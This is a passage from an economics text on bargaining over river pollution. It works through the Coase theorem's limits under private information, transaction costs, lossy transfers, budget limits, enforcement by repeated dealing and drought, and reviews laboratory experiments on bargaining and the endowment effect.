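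- each party knows its own figure, and neither figure gives any clue to the other
- each figure may lie anywhere in a certain range, and the two ranges overlap
- payoffs are linear in money and neither party minds risk
- either party can refuse to take part once it knows its own figure
- nobody else puts in money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure leads to a clean-up exactly when the damage exceeds the cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite could cover every procedure at once because of the revelation principle. A mediator who received both parties' figures in confidence could reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any bargaining game. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would have the same effect as departing from their equilibrium strategy in the original game. It is therefore enough to examine procedures in which both parties tell the truth.

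A mediator can get both parties to report truthfully by making sure that neither party's report affects its own price, but this requires a subsidy. When damage exceeds cost, the downstream party pays the upstream party's cost, and the upstream party receives the downstream party's damage. With a cost of 70 and damage of 100, the mediator collects 70 and pays out 100, so the other 30, which is the whole gain from the deal, has to come from outside. If both figures are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the average subsidy is 16.7, which is also the average gain from bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy can get both truthful reports and a deal whenever damage exceeds cost.

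Without a subsidy, the best procedure for these ranges leads to a clean-up only if the damage exceeds the cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. That happens in 9 cases out of 32, whereas cleaning is worthwhile in 16. Each of the 7 missed deals would have gained the parties less than 25, so they still get 84% of the possible gain.

A simple game can reach this limit. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the downstream party's price is at least as high as the upstream party's, they settle at the average. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the upstream party asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25 and the downstream party offers two thirds of its damage plus 8.3. With a cost of 70 and damage of 100, the upstream party asks for 71.7, the downstream party offers 75, and they settle at 73.3. If the damage is 90, the downstream party offers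 only 68.3, so they don't settle and lose a joint gain of 20.

When costs or damage are private knowledge, it is much harder to tell a failed negotiation from a case with nothing to agree on. Under the best procedure, 23 of 32 pairs end without a deal. Of these, 16 had nothing to gain from a deal and 7 had something to gain. Even afterwards, neither party can be sure which group its pair belongs to unless the other reveals its cost or damage.

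### How to escape the theorem

Private information need not prevent agreement if the highest possible cost is below the lowest possible damage. Suppose the cost is between 40 and 70 and the damage is between 80 and 120. A fixed payment of 75 suits both parties in every case, and neither has to reveal their exact figure. If the ranges overlap, an engineer's estimate that rules out the highest costs may be enough to separate them.

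Ohio Electric's case only seems to contradict this. A payment of 1 would always get the plant built, and the plant was always worth building, but a fixed payment works only if the polluter would otherwise do nothing. The company had an even chance of building it without payment, so the payment was worth only w/2 to New York.

The impossibility result also depends on the other assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's figure is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then works perfectly, because trade is worthwhile only when the figures are 1 and 3, and 2 lies between them. If there is even a small chance of the values in between, the impossibility result holds again. If the two figures are correlated, side bets on each other's reports can usually restore efficiency, but Klibanoff and Morduch call these schemes unrealistic because the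 bets would have to be very large.

Dropping the assumption that payoffs are linear in money can also help. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, suppose that people value the good more as they become richer, as a town might value clean water. They find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' private information does not affect their payoffs too strongly. Such wealth effects rule out the invariance Coase claimed, but they may help the parties reach an efficient deal.

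### The pull towards whoever holds the right

Private information also undermines the claim that the law does not affect the state of the river. If the upstream party has the right to pollute, the best procedure leads to a clean river only when the damage exceeds the cost by 25 or more. If the downstream party has a right to clean water, the river becomes dirty only when the cost exceeds the damage by 25 or more. When the two figures are less than 25 apart, which happens in 44% of cases, the river is clean only if the downstream party has that right.

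McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended this to partial cuts. In their main example, each further unit of pollution is worth less to the polluter and does more damage than the last, and each side knows only how strongly pollution affects it. If both strengths are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the efficient amount of pollution averages half the maximum. They prove that average pollution is below half if the victim holds the right and above half if the polluter does, in every equilibrium of every voluntary bargaining game. They found the same bias in a laboratory experiment, reported in *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem* (2000).

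### Dividing or auctioning the right

If the starting position causes part of the trouble, a different one might reduce it. Samuelson (1985), in *A comment on the Coase theorem*, proposed that the two parties bid for the right to pollute. As Neeman (1999) describes this auction in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, the higher bidder gets the right and pays half of the average bid to the other party.

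With cost and damage both between 0 and 100, as before, each party does best to bid two thirds of its own figure plus 16.7. A polluter with a cost of 70 bids 63.3, and a victim with damage of 100 bids 83.3. The victim wins, pays 36.7, and can insist on clean water. The party with more at stake always wins, so the result is always efficient, and no outside money is needed.

A party that already holds the right may refuse to join the auction. A polluter that may lawfully discharge loses nothing by staying away, and with these figures it would do better on average to do so whenever cleaning would cost it more than about 18. The auction therefore works only if nobody holds the right yet or an authority can force the parties to take part.

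Dividing the right between the polluter and the victim makes an efficient agreement easier to reach than giving it all to one of them. If the polluter may discharge up to half its waste, either party may end up buying from the other. A polluter that exaggerates its cost in the hope of being paid more to clean up may instead pay more for permission to pollute. When cost and damage are proportional to the discharge and both figures range from 0 to 100, a fully efficient voluntary procedure exists if the polluter's share of the right is between 21% and 79%. With an even split, both parties would willingly join Samuelson's auction.

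Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer found that business partners who want to separate can do so efficiently if their shares are about equal. Neeman applied the idea to a factory and the residents of a town. In one of his examples with 15 residents, a division is efficient only if the factory's share is between 53.1% and 53.8%. Changing slightly how quickly the benefits of production and of clean air level off leaves no efficient division. The range of efficient divisions is much wider with only two parties.

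Countries that share a river could see this as another argument for the doctrine that each is entitled to an equitable share, but an upstream country that can discharge freely still has no reason to accept that doctrine.

Leaving the right unassigned might also help. Schmitz (2001), in *The Coase Theorem, Private Information, and the Benefits of Not Assigning Property Rights*, gives an example with a few possible costs and values in which bargaining is more efficient if nobody holds the right at first. The example proves that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. It is also hard to reconcile with Deryugina and colleagues' finding that unclear rights send many disputes to court.

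Courts can also let the polluter discharge if it pays a set amount in damages, which lawyers call a liability rule. If the amount is 50 in the example, the polluter discharges only when cleaning would cost it more than 50. Without any negotiation, this rule achieves 75% of the gain that perfect bargaining would bring when the polluter starts with the right to pollute. The best voluntary bargaining can reach 84% of that gain.

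Segal and Whinston (2013) found in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that such a rule cannot achieve full efficiency, even if the parties can bargain afterwards. When cost and damage are both uniformly distributed, the best payment equals the average damage. A payment near the bottom or top of the range does worse than giving the right to one side. The rule also requires a court that can make the polluter pay.

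The parties could instead commit to a deal before either knows its own cost or damage, for example before the factory is built. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed procedures that are efficient and need no outside money. These procedures are consistent with the theorem because a party may expect to do worse than with no deal once it learns its own figure. A downstream country that turned out to suffer little damage might still have to pay more than the clean water was worth to it.

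## Payments that shrink, talks that cost money and promises no court enforces

Two parties can fail to agree even when neither has private information. In the example where clean-up costs 70 and damage is 100, the condition for agreement depends on which one of the theorem's other assumptions is relaxed.

### Payments that lose value on the way

A government that pays a neighbour has to raise the money, administer the payment and persuade its own voters. Suppose the downstream party must spend (1 + λ)t for the upstream party to receive t, so that with λ = 0.2 it spends 120 to deliver 100. The upstream party still needs at least 70, and the downstream party will still spend at most 100. They can agree only if:

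(1 + λ) × 70 ≤ 100

This gives λ ≤ 3/7, or about 0.43. In general, the damage must be at least (1 + λ) times the clean-up cost.

On the graph of payoffs, the loss makes the edge of the feasible set steeper. The edge still starts at (−70, 0), where the upstream party cleans up without being paid. From there, each unit the upstream party gains now lowers the downstream party's payoff by 1 + λ units instead of one.

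| Upstream party receives | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff, λ = 0 | Downstream payoff, λ = 0.2 | Downstream payoff, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | −35 | −35 | −42 | −52.5 |
| 70 | 0 | −70 | −84 | −105 |
| 80 | 10 | −80 | −96 | −120 |

The disagreement point is (0, −100). With λ = 0.2, a deal is possible because the edge passes above this point, at −84. In the Nash solution, the downstream party spends 92 and the upstream party receives 76.7. Their gains of 8 and 6.7 add up to about half of the original 30, and the rest is lost in the transfer. With λ = 0.5, the edge passes below the disagreement point, so no payment leaves both better off. A law forcing the upstream party to clean up would still raise the joint payoff by 30.

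The state of the river now depends on who holds the right. With λ = 0.5 and damage of 100, the upstream party would have to spend 150 to buy permission to pollute, so a downstream party with a right to clean water gets it if clean-up costs less than 150. The legal right determines the outcome at every clean-up cost between 67 and 150.

Losses do less harm when the polluter can make a partial cut. In van der Laan and Moes's example, the first small cuts cost the upstream country almost nothing, so the countries can still agree on a smaller cut at any finite loss. With λ = 0.5, the best upstream discharge is about 0.216, compared with 0.162 without losses and 0.397 without a deal.

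### The same target for both, or no payment

Many treaties use either payments or targets suited to each country, but not both. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer agreed to the same 20% cut from 1986 levels, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer members with the cost. The 1994 Oslo Protocol gave each country its own ceiling for sulphur emissions, such as 737,000 tonnes for France in 2010, without any payments. Bayramoglu and Jacques (2015), in *International Environmental Agreements*, asked which design does better when payments lose value.

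Their two countries pollute each other, as they might through the air. Country 1 minds the pollution more. Without payments, country 2 accepts only a modest target and country 1 does most of the cleaning, even where that costs more. Suppose both countries instead adopt the average of the two targets. The total clean-up stays the same, country 1 saves money and country 2 bears an extra cost. Country 1 can make up for that extra cost and still come out ahead if:

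(1 + λ) × country 2's extra cost < country 1's saving

Bayramoglu and Jacques prove that the uniform target with payments then gives a higher Nash product, their measure of total welfare. A similar test, starting from the best uniform target, shows when separate targets without payments are better.

In their numerical example, each unit of clean-up by either country is worth 1 to country 1 and 0.1 to country 2. Cleaning a units costs country 1 0.05a² and country 2 0.015a². (They drop the decimals from some of the clean-up figures, which the table restores.)

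| Agreement | Clean-up by country 1 | Clean-up by country 2 | Payoff to country 1 | Payoff to country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets, no payment | 17.0 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Same target, λ = 0.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Same target, λ = 5 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |

With separate targets, the last unit of clean-up costs country 1 about 1.70 and country 2 0.24. If both moved to the average target, country 1 would save 6.6 and country 2 would lose 1.4, so the uniform target passes the test as long as country 1 spends less than about 4.8 for each 1 that country 2 receives.

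With λ = 0.1, moving from separate targets to a uniform target raises the sum of the payoffs from 12.2 to 17.7. Country 1 would still rather have separate targets, because the uniform target lowers its own payoff from 10.7 to 9.3. When payments are allowed, country 2 can take its share of the gain in cash. Bayramoglu and Jacques use this to explain why a country might resist a treaty that would leave it better off than no treaty.

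Country 1's resistance in this example depends on where the talks start. They assume that neither country would clean anything without a treaty. But under their rule for countries that don't cooperate, country 1 would clean 10 units for its own benefit and country 2 would clean 3.3, for payoffs of 8.3 and 1.2. Bargaining from there, they would get 12.8 and 5.2 with the uniform target at λ = 0.1, and 10.7 and 1.5 with separate targets, so both prefer the uniform target. With other numbers, country 1 might still resist. Their general proof shows that country 2 always gains from the uniform target when the test holds, but country 1 gains only if a further condition also holds.

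On a river, only the design with payments is available, because the upstream country gains nothing from its neighbour's cuts.

### A buyer with only 50

Suppose payments again arrive in full, but the downstream party has only 50 and cannot borrow. A deal is now possible only if the clean-up costs no more than the damage and no more than 50. If the upstream party can clean up only by building a complete treatment plant, and the plant costs more than 50, the river stays dirty.

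If the upstream party can clean any share of its waste at constant cost, a payment of 50 covers up to 5/7 of the clean-up. If damage falls in proportion, this reduces it from 100 to 29. But the downstream party gets that much cleaning only if the upstream party sells at cost, because any profit comes out of the same 50. Under the Nash solution, the downstream party spends all 50 and gains 10.7, while the upstream party cleans only 61% of the waste and gains 7.5. A higher price now makes the river dirtier as well as changing how the parties divide the gain, which was its only effect when the buyer had enough money.

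Who holds the right again affects how clean the river is, as well as who pays. A downstream party with a right to clean water needs no money to get a clean river. If the upstream party has a right to pollute instead, the river stays dirty or is only partly cleaned when the downstream party cannot pay enough. Victims without money or credit therefore have the most to lose from a law that lets others pollute.

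### How wealth changes the efficient river

Even a town with enough money to pay for cleaning may value clean water more when it is richer. Suppose a town has 140, and its well-being is its money multiplied by 1 + x, where x is the share of the waste that the upstream party cleans. Cleaning a share x costs 70x. The most the town will pay for a little more cleaning, per unit of x, is its money divided by 1 + x.

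- If the upstream party holds the right and sells at cost, the town buys half the clean-up for 35. It has 105 left, and 105/1.5 = 70, so it wants no more.
- If the town holds the right, it starts with a clean river and 140. Since 140/2 = 70, it has no reason to sell any of its clean water for the 70 that cleaning costs.

Both results are efficient, because in each the next bit of cleaning is worth exactly what it costs. But the river is fully clean if the town holds the legal right and half clean if it doesn't, because the right is a form of wealth and a wealthier town wants more clean water.

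In 1995 the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked which preferences make the amount of pollution independent of who holds the rights. In his model, a polluter and a victim trade pollution rights at a price that neither can influence. Economists already knew that payoffs linear in money are sufficient. Such preferences are called parallel because extra money moves a party to a higher indifference curve of the same shape. The 70/100 example has parallel preferences, but the town above does not. Hurwicz argued that the condition is also necessary, which would limit Coase's invariance claim to this special case. Later work has questioned the result and proposed an alternative condition. The efficiency claim still holds with income effects, but there is then no single efficient level of pollution.

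### Costs that come before the talks

Coase argued that parties will make a deal if it is worth more to them than the total cost of arranging it. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2006) shows that a deal can fail even when the gain exceeds that cost, if the parties have to pay some of it, such as for testing the water or hiring lawyers, before they negotiate.

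In the example, splitting the gain of 30 equally gives each party 15 and sets the price at 85. Suppose the downstream party must first spend 16 and the upstream party 1. These costs total 17, so a deal would still leave 13 to share. But the downstream party would spend 16 + 85 = 101 to avoid damage of 100, so it does not take part. Each party's share of the gain must cover its own advance costs.

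The upstream party could solve this by lowering its price, but once the talks begin it has no reason to. The downstream party has spent its 16 whether or not they agree, so the gain from agreement is still 30 and the price is still 85. If the same costs were due only when the parties signed, the downstream party would pay at most 84 and the upstream party would accept no less than 71. They would settle at 77.5, and each would gain 6.5. Legal fees work this way when a lawyer charges only if the deal succeeds.

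A longer negotiation would not produce a deal either. In Felli's lecture slides *EC516 Contracts and Organisations for Research Students* (2009), the parties take turns making offers and pay their costs again in every round. A party responding to an offer can expect no more than it would get by waiting for its own turn to make one, which is at most the gain minus both parties' costs. Here that limit is 13, so a party that must spend 16 to attend will stay away.

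### Why paying the other's cost may not help

The upstream party would gain 14 from the deal, so it could offer to pay part of the downstream party's 16. Anderlini and Felli object that this offer is itself an agreement, which also costs money to negotiate.

Suppose each party must spend 0.5 before they discuss the contribution. Once the downstream party has spent this, any contribution of 1 or more is enough to persuade it to go on, because 15 + 1 covers the 16 it still has to spend. The upstream party therefore offers 1. Counting the 0.5, the downstream party ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had not taken part. It expects this, so it does not come to the preliminary talks. A further round of talks about the 0.5 would have its own costs and fail in the same way. In Felli's slides, a new cost of 1 for each party is enough to prevent a deal with a joint gain of 60.

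*Costly Coasian Contracts* (1997), the working paper that preceded the 2006 article, also finds an equilibrium in which the contribution works. Both parties treat an offer below 1.5 as the end of the deal, so the upstream party offers 1.5. Anderlini and Felli reject this equilibrium because both parties would still do better by going ahead after an offer of 1, so they would not carry out the threat to end the deal. Even if they did, they would have paid two sets of costs to reach one agreement.

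Anderlini and Felli's argument is strongest when the upstream party can keep the whole gain from its contribution. If the parties split that gain equally, the contribution would be 7.5, which easily covers an advance cost of 0.5. Anderlini and Felli report the same failure under several other ways of negotiating the contribution, but an equal split is a reasonable assumption in a model that divides the main gain equally. The problem also matters less for countries that already have a river commission, because they have paid many of these costs for other reasons.

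The working paper finds that when the parties can choose how carefully to prepare, they prepare too little, however they split the gain. Suppose that spending 1 more on drafting would raise the gain by 1.6. A party that receives half the gain would get back 0.8, so it doesn't spend the money. The parties may sign a treaty, but it will cover less than would be worthwhile for them together.

### Payment after the clean-up

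Two countries often have no court that can make them keep an agreement. *Self-enforcing Agreements on Water Allocation* (Ansink, 2009) studies a river where the upstream country delivers water each year and the downstream country pays afterwards. If they deal only once, the downstream country keeps its money after it gets the water. The upstream country expects this, so it delivers no extra water.

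The same thing happens with a clean-up, but dealing every year can change it. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit next year. Suppose that after any breach, the upstream party never cleans again and the downstream party never pays again. A downstream party that refuses to pay t saves t this year and then loses 100 a year instead of t. One unit in every later year is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so it pays if:

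t ≤ (100 − t) × δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to t ≤ 100δ. The upstream party needs t to be at least 70. It then gains nothing by skipping the clean-up, because it is paid only in years when it cleans. A payment that satisfies both conditions exists if 70 ≤ 100δ, so δ must be at least 0.7. In general, the clean-up cost must not exceed the discount factor times the damage.

Interest alone rarely pushes a yearly discount factor that low, but δ also includes the chance that the arrangement will survive. If a unit of money next year is worth 0.95 today and there is a one-in-four chance each year that a new government will end the deal, δ is 0.71 and the deal only just holds. Long intervals between payments also lower δ. At 0.95 a year, it falls to just below 0.7 over seven years.

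The need for a self-enforcing deal also affects the price. With δ = 0.8, the highest payment the downstream party will keep making is 80, so the parties cannot keep to the price of 85. If the downstream party pays first, the upstream party could take the money and save the 70 by not cleaning, so it cleans only if the payment is at least 70/δ, or 87.5. Changing the order moves the range of payments that support the deal from 70–80 to 87.5–100. The deal needs a δ of at least 0.7 either way.

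Ansink found a similar effect on the division of the gain. He also required that the parties not want to abandon a punishment that hurts them both. If they care little about the future, the only agreement that can then be sustained is the downstream incremental distribution, which gives the whole gain to the downstream country. In the clean-up example, too, the last price that can be sustained as δ falls towards 0.7 is 70. *Sustainable Agreements on Stochastic River Flow* similarly concludes that sustainable agreements give downstream parties the larger share of the benefits. This result contradicts the common view that an upstream position brings power, although it depends on payment coming last.

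Obstacles that would not prevent a deal separately can prevent one together. The parties can agree if δ = 0.8 or λ = 0.2 applies alone. If both apply, the downstream party would have to spend 84 to deliver 70, but it will not keep spending more than 80.

### What dry years do to a promise

River flows change from year to year, and the temptation to break an agreement changes with them. Kilgour and Dinar, in *Are Stable Agreements for Sharing International River Waters Now Possible?*, noted that agreements on sharing water often last only until the first drought. Ansink gives the example of Mexico, which from 1992 to 1997 failed to deliver the average amount of water it owed the United States under a 1944 treaty.

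Suppose that one year in five is dry, and that cleaning then costs 90, because a low river dilutes less waste, and 65 in other years. The average cost is still 70, and the damage is still 100 a year. In a dry year with a payment of p, the downstream party can save p by not paying, and the upstream party can save 90 − p by not cleaning. Changing p moves the temptation from one party to the other, but the two always add up to 90. The only thing that holds the parties to the deal is the future gain, which averages 30 a year between them:

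90 ≤ 30 × δ/(1 − δ)

So δ must now be at least 0.75. Varying costs make the agreement harder to sustain even though the average cost is unchanged. Damage that varies around the same average makes no difference as long as cleaning is worthwhile every year, because the water has already arrived clean when the payment falls due.

One remedy is a treaty that adjusts to the river's flow. *Flexible Water Sharing within an International River Basin* (Kilgour and Dinar, 2001) describes a mechanism that allocates water efficiently at every possible flow. Ansink objects that the mechanism guarantees efficiency but not stability, because it leaves out the countries' repeated dealings and their temptation to defect.

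In the clean-up example, the efficient treaty is harder to keep than one that excuses the upstream party from cleaning in dry years. Cleaning in a dry year is worth 10 to the two parties together, so an efficient treaty requires it. Excusing the upstream party loses that 10, but it lowers the largest temptation from 90 to 65, so δ needs to be only about 0.70. If δ is between 0.70 and 0.75, the parties do better with the less efficient treaty, because they can keep it and could not keep the efficient one.

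Ansink proves that if countries care enough about the future, any efficient agreement can last despite uncertain flows. His proof assumes that each year's flow is independent of the last, but droughts can last several years. If one dry year makes another more likely, the expected future gain is smaller just when the temptation to break the agreement is greatest, and in the example δ would have to be above 0.75.

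## Laboratory bargains and neighbours after a lawsuit

The models so far predict that two parties who each care only about their own payoff will agree on whatever gives the highest joint payoff, and that neither will accept less than it could get without a deal. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, tested both predictions by letting students bargain for cash. McAdams (1998) describes the sessions in a survey of experiments in law and economics.

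Two students sat in a room, and a coin flip made one of them the "controller". The controller could pick a number from a list without the other's consent, and the number set how many dollars each would take home. One of the lists looked like this:

| Number | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
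| 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The list can represent a river dispute, though nobody mentioned pollution. If the number is the amount discharged, A is the polluter, who does best at 6, and B is the downstream user, who does best at 0. Together they do best at 1.

Both students could see the whole list. The experimenters told the student without control that he or she could try to influence the choice and offer the controller part or all of his or her earnings. They also supplied a form for recording a deal and paid the students according to what they had signed. The students could therefore negotiate at no cost, knew each other's payoffs, and had a contract that the experimenters would enforce, which is nearly everything the modern Coase theorem requires.

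If A is the controller and the talks fail, A picks 6, so the disagreement point is (11, 0). Number 1 gives A only $4, so B has to pay A at least $7 to choose it and can pay up to $10. If B is the controller, the disagreement point is (0, 12), and A has to pay B at least $2 and can pay up to $4. Under the Nash bargaining solution, A ends up with $12.50 when A is the controller, and B ends up with $13 when B is.

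Almost every pair found the best number, and most groups still did so when Hoffman and Spitzer made the task harder:

| Version | Groups that chose the highest joint payoff |
|---|---|
| Two people, all payoffs visible | 23 of 24 |
| Two people, each sees only his or her own payoffs | 19 of 20 |
| Three people, all payoffs visible | 27 of 29 |
| Three people, own payoffs only, one controller | 19 of 21 |
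| Three people, own payoffs only, two joint controllers | 9 of 15 |

In the last version each of the two controllers picked a number and the lower one counted.

These rates don't show that the payments mattered, since students might prefer the highest joint payoff even without them. Harrison and McKee (1985), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Coase Theorem*, tested this with a very similar design. None of 12 decisions reached the highest joint payoff when students could not pay each other, compared with 15 of 17 when they could. In another version, where neither student could decide alone and both risked a poor payoff if they disagreed, 33 of 34 decisions reached that payoff.

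### Controllers who accepted too little

The second prediction was much less accurate. Over half of the 114 bargains in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments ended within a dollar of an even split, and more controllers split the money evenly than kept at least as much as they could have taken without an agreement.

In the list above, an even split gives each student $7. If B controls the choice, B can pick 0 and take $12 without A's agreement. To reach the even split, B instead lets A have number 1 and pays A $3, which leaves B $5 below the least that B should accept. In the river version, a town with a right to clean water would be paying the polluter to pollute a little. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, noted that game theory rules out any settlement that gives the winner of the coin flip less than $12.

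They suspected the coin flip was the cause, because a student who wins control by luck may not feel entitled to use it. So they chose some controllers by coin flip and others by a simple game, and told some in each group that the winner had earned the right to be controller.

| How the student became controller | Told that the winner had earned the right | Nearly even splits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip or game | No | 61% |
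| Coin flip | Yes | 50% |
| Game | Yes | 32% |

The experimenters' description of the right had a clearer effect on the price than how the student had won it. More than 90% of pairs still reached the highest joint payoff, so the feeling of having earned the right changed the price but not the efficiency of the bargain.

Harrison and McKee found two other influences: how much there was to gain from agreement, and practice. Students split equally in 9 of 15 cases when the gain was $1, but in only 1 of 9 when it was $2. Some students first played the version in which both had to agree, and when they later became sole controllers, 13 of 17 took at least as much as they could have secured alone. Students who have needed the other's consent probably notice when they no longer need it.

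The groups are small, but both studies suggest that the generous controllers were reacting to trivial stakes and a right that nobody had explained. The even splits are therefore a poor guide to how two governments would bargain over a river. They do show that a table of money payoffs may leave out something the parties care about, in which case the true disagreement point differs from the one an economist would take from the table.

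Concern for fairness can also prevent a deal. McAdams suggests that people might think it unfair for a polluter to profit by being paid to stop. In the river example, cleaning costs 70 and the damage is 100. If the downstream town would give up 31 to avoid the humiliation of paying a polluter, it will pay at most 69, so there is no bargaining range. Hoffman and Spitzer's students could not have reacted this way, because neither student in a pair had harmed the other.

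### Harder bargains

Don Coursey joined Hoffman and Spitzer in 1987 for an experiment with a physical harm. Student A always received $10, while student B received $20 only if A held a very bitter liquid in his or her mouth for 20 seconds, and otherwise nothing. In a separate experiment, people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so both students would gain if B paid A between $4 and $20. All 22 pairs chose the tasting when B was the controller, and 16 of 18 did when A was.

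Of these experiments, this one most resembles a dispute between a polluter and a victim, and the law made little difference to the result. But the bargain was very easy, because B gained five times what the taste cost A, and even the highest survey estimate of that cost, $15, was less than B's gain.

Stewart Schwab's 1988 experiment gave the theorem less support. Students in labour-relations courses played a union and a company bargaining over wages, holidays, noise, and the company's right to move work to a non-union plant. They earned points towards their grade instead of cash. Each side knew only its own point values and could talk about them, but could not show the other side the sheet that listed them.

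Of 108 contracts, only 20% captured all the available gains. Every contract contained the efficient noise clause, 65% had the efficient rule on moving work, and 31% included enough holidays. Schwab also varied whether the company could move work if the contract did not mention it. This made no significant difference to how many contracts kept the work in place, as Coase's invariance claim predicts, but unions got better contracts overall when the rule favoured them.

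McAdams lists several possible reasons for the low efficiency. Bargaining over four issues may be harder than bargaining over one, students may try less hard without cash payments, or a realistic dispute may provoke feelings that a list of numbers does not. Schwab's experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Adding people had surprisingly little effect. In 1986 Hoffman and Spitzer had groups of three to twenty make 445 decisions, and the groups reached the highest joint payoff in 93% of them. Groups of ten and twenty did so 98% of the time. But nobody in these groups could gain by staying away from the talks, because Hoffman and Spitzer had brought everyone into the same room.

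Meeting in person itself helps people reach a deal. Many bargaining experiments keep the parties anonymous, and they often fail to agree even when both sides can see that they would gain from a deal. Deryugina and colleagues report a 2007 meta-analysis by Prante and others, which statistically pooled earlier experiments and found that face-to-face talks and better information made an efficient deal more likely, while transaction costs and time limits made it less likely.

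Clear rights mattered less than one might expect. Bar-Gill and Engel let either party block the transaction, in which case the experimenter took the good away for minimal compensation, yet most of the efficiency remained. Their design resembles Harrison and McKee's version in which both students had to agree. In both experiments, each side did badly without a deal, whereas an upstream country that keeps discharging can do quite well without one.

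### When a student can hide the number

Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs did well even when each student saw only his or her own payoffs. The students could tell each other their figures and apparently did so honestly enough, so the result may not contradict the theory that private information prevents deals.

McKelvey and Page compared two-person bargaining with complete and with private information in a laboratory experiment. With private information, the pairs were significantly less efficient, their agreements lay closer to the disagreement point, and talks often broke down.

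McKelvey and Page concluded that the Coase theorem failed in this setting and that a generalised version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result fitted the data better. That result implies only that some inefficiency is unavoidable, so any sizeable shortfall is consistent with it. The bias towards the disagreement point is more informative, because careless or confused bargaining would not obviously favour whoever held the right.

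Surveys of the experiments are consistent with both findings. According to Deryugina and colleagues, Camerer and Talley's 2007 review found that private information did not stop people from reaching an efficient deal, but asymmetric information, where one side knows more than the other, made them less willing to trade. This effect was weaker when property rights were less secure.

### The same evidence, read from two sides

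Two people can also disagree about the same documents. In 1993 George Loewenstein and others gave students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case and assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant. The pairs had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the defendant would pay the award a judge had already chosen, and both would pay legal costs.

Before the talks, each student privately predicted the award. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', although both had read the same pages and the judge's figure was only $30,560. (The students played for a small fraction of these sums.)

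Suppose a polluter and a victim dispute compensation, and a trial would cost each side 5. If both expect an award of 30, the polluter will pay up to 35 to avoid the trial and the victim will accept 25 or more. If the polluter expects 25 and the victim expects 40, the polluter will pay at most 30 and the victim wants at least 35. An amount acceptable to both exists only if the victim's prediction exceeds the polluter's by no more than the combined cost of the trial.

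In the experiment, the size of the legal costs made no significant difference to settlement, although by this arithmetic expensive trials should produce more settlements. The students' views of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart, and this gap predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their predictions of the award. Loewenstein and colleagues thought that students judged fairness on the merits of the case and ignored what a trial would cost.

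A 1995 follow-up by the same researchers changed only whether pairs learned their roles before or after reading the case. Pairs that learned them afterwards settled 94% of the time, and pairs that learned them beforehand settled 72% of the time. People who already know which side they are on seem to read the evidence in their own favour. Two countries that each believe the law gives them the river are like the pairs that knew their roles beforehand, and exchanging more legal documents might not help them.

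### Asking more than one would pay

Coase's argument also requires people to treat a payment they turn down like a payment they make, as his cattle-raiser did. But Farnsworth reports in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* that people in experiments routinely demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect.

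Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published the best-known test in 1990. They gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the owners sell to the others. Because they handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them most, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In four successive markets, students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner asked $5.25 and the median buyer offered no more than $2.75.

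When the same students traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated amount of cash, the number of trades was about what theory predicts. The students therefore understood the market, and the shortage of mug trades had to do with the mugs themselves. In another experiment, a third group, the choosers, did not own a mug but had the same choice as the sellers, to go home with a mug or with cash. The median seller wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the median chooser wanted $3.12 to go without one, close to the $2.87 that the median buyer would pay.

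Suppose that holding a right multiplies the price a party asks for it by k. A downstream town has a right to clean water, pollution would cause it 100 in damage, and clean-up would cost the upstream polluter 120. The polluter will therefore pay up to 120 for permission to pollute. Without the multiplier the town would ask for 100, but with it the town asks for 100k, so there is no deal if k is above 1.2. If k is about 2.5, as with the mugs, the town will sell only to a polluter whose clean-up costs at least 250.

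The token result suggests that the effect is weaker for the mill. Its clean-up cost is money, like a token, so a mill with the right to pollute would probably still accept a little over 70 to clean up. The town's bathing place is more like the mug. If so, the river is clean at cleaning costs of up to 100 when the mill holds the right, and up to 250 when the town does. Between those two costs, whether the river is clean depends on who holds the legal right.

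It is harder to say whether anything is lost when the town refuses 120. The refusal is efficient if the bathing place is really worth 250 to people who have it, but if they ask for 250 only out of a habit of asking high prices, the two sides have missed a deal.

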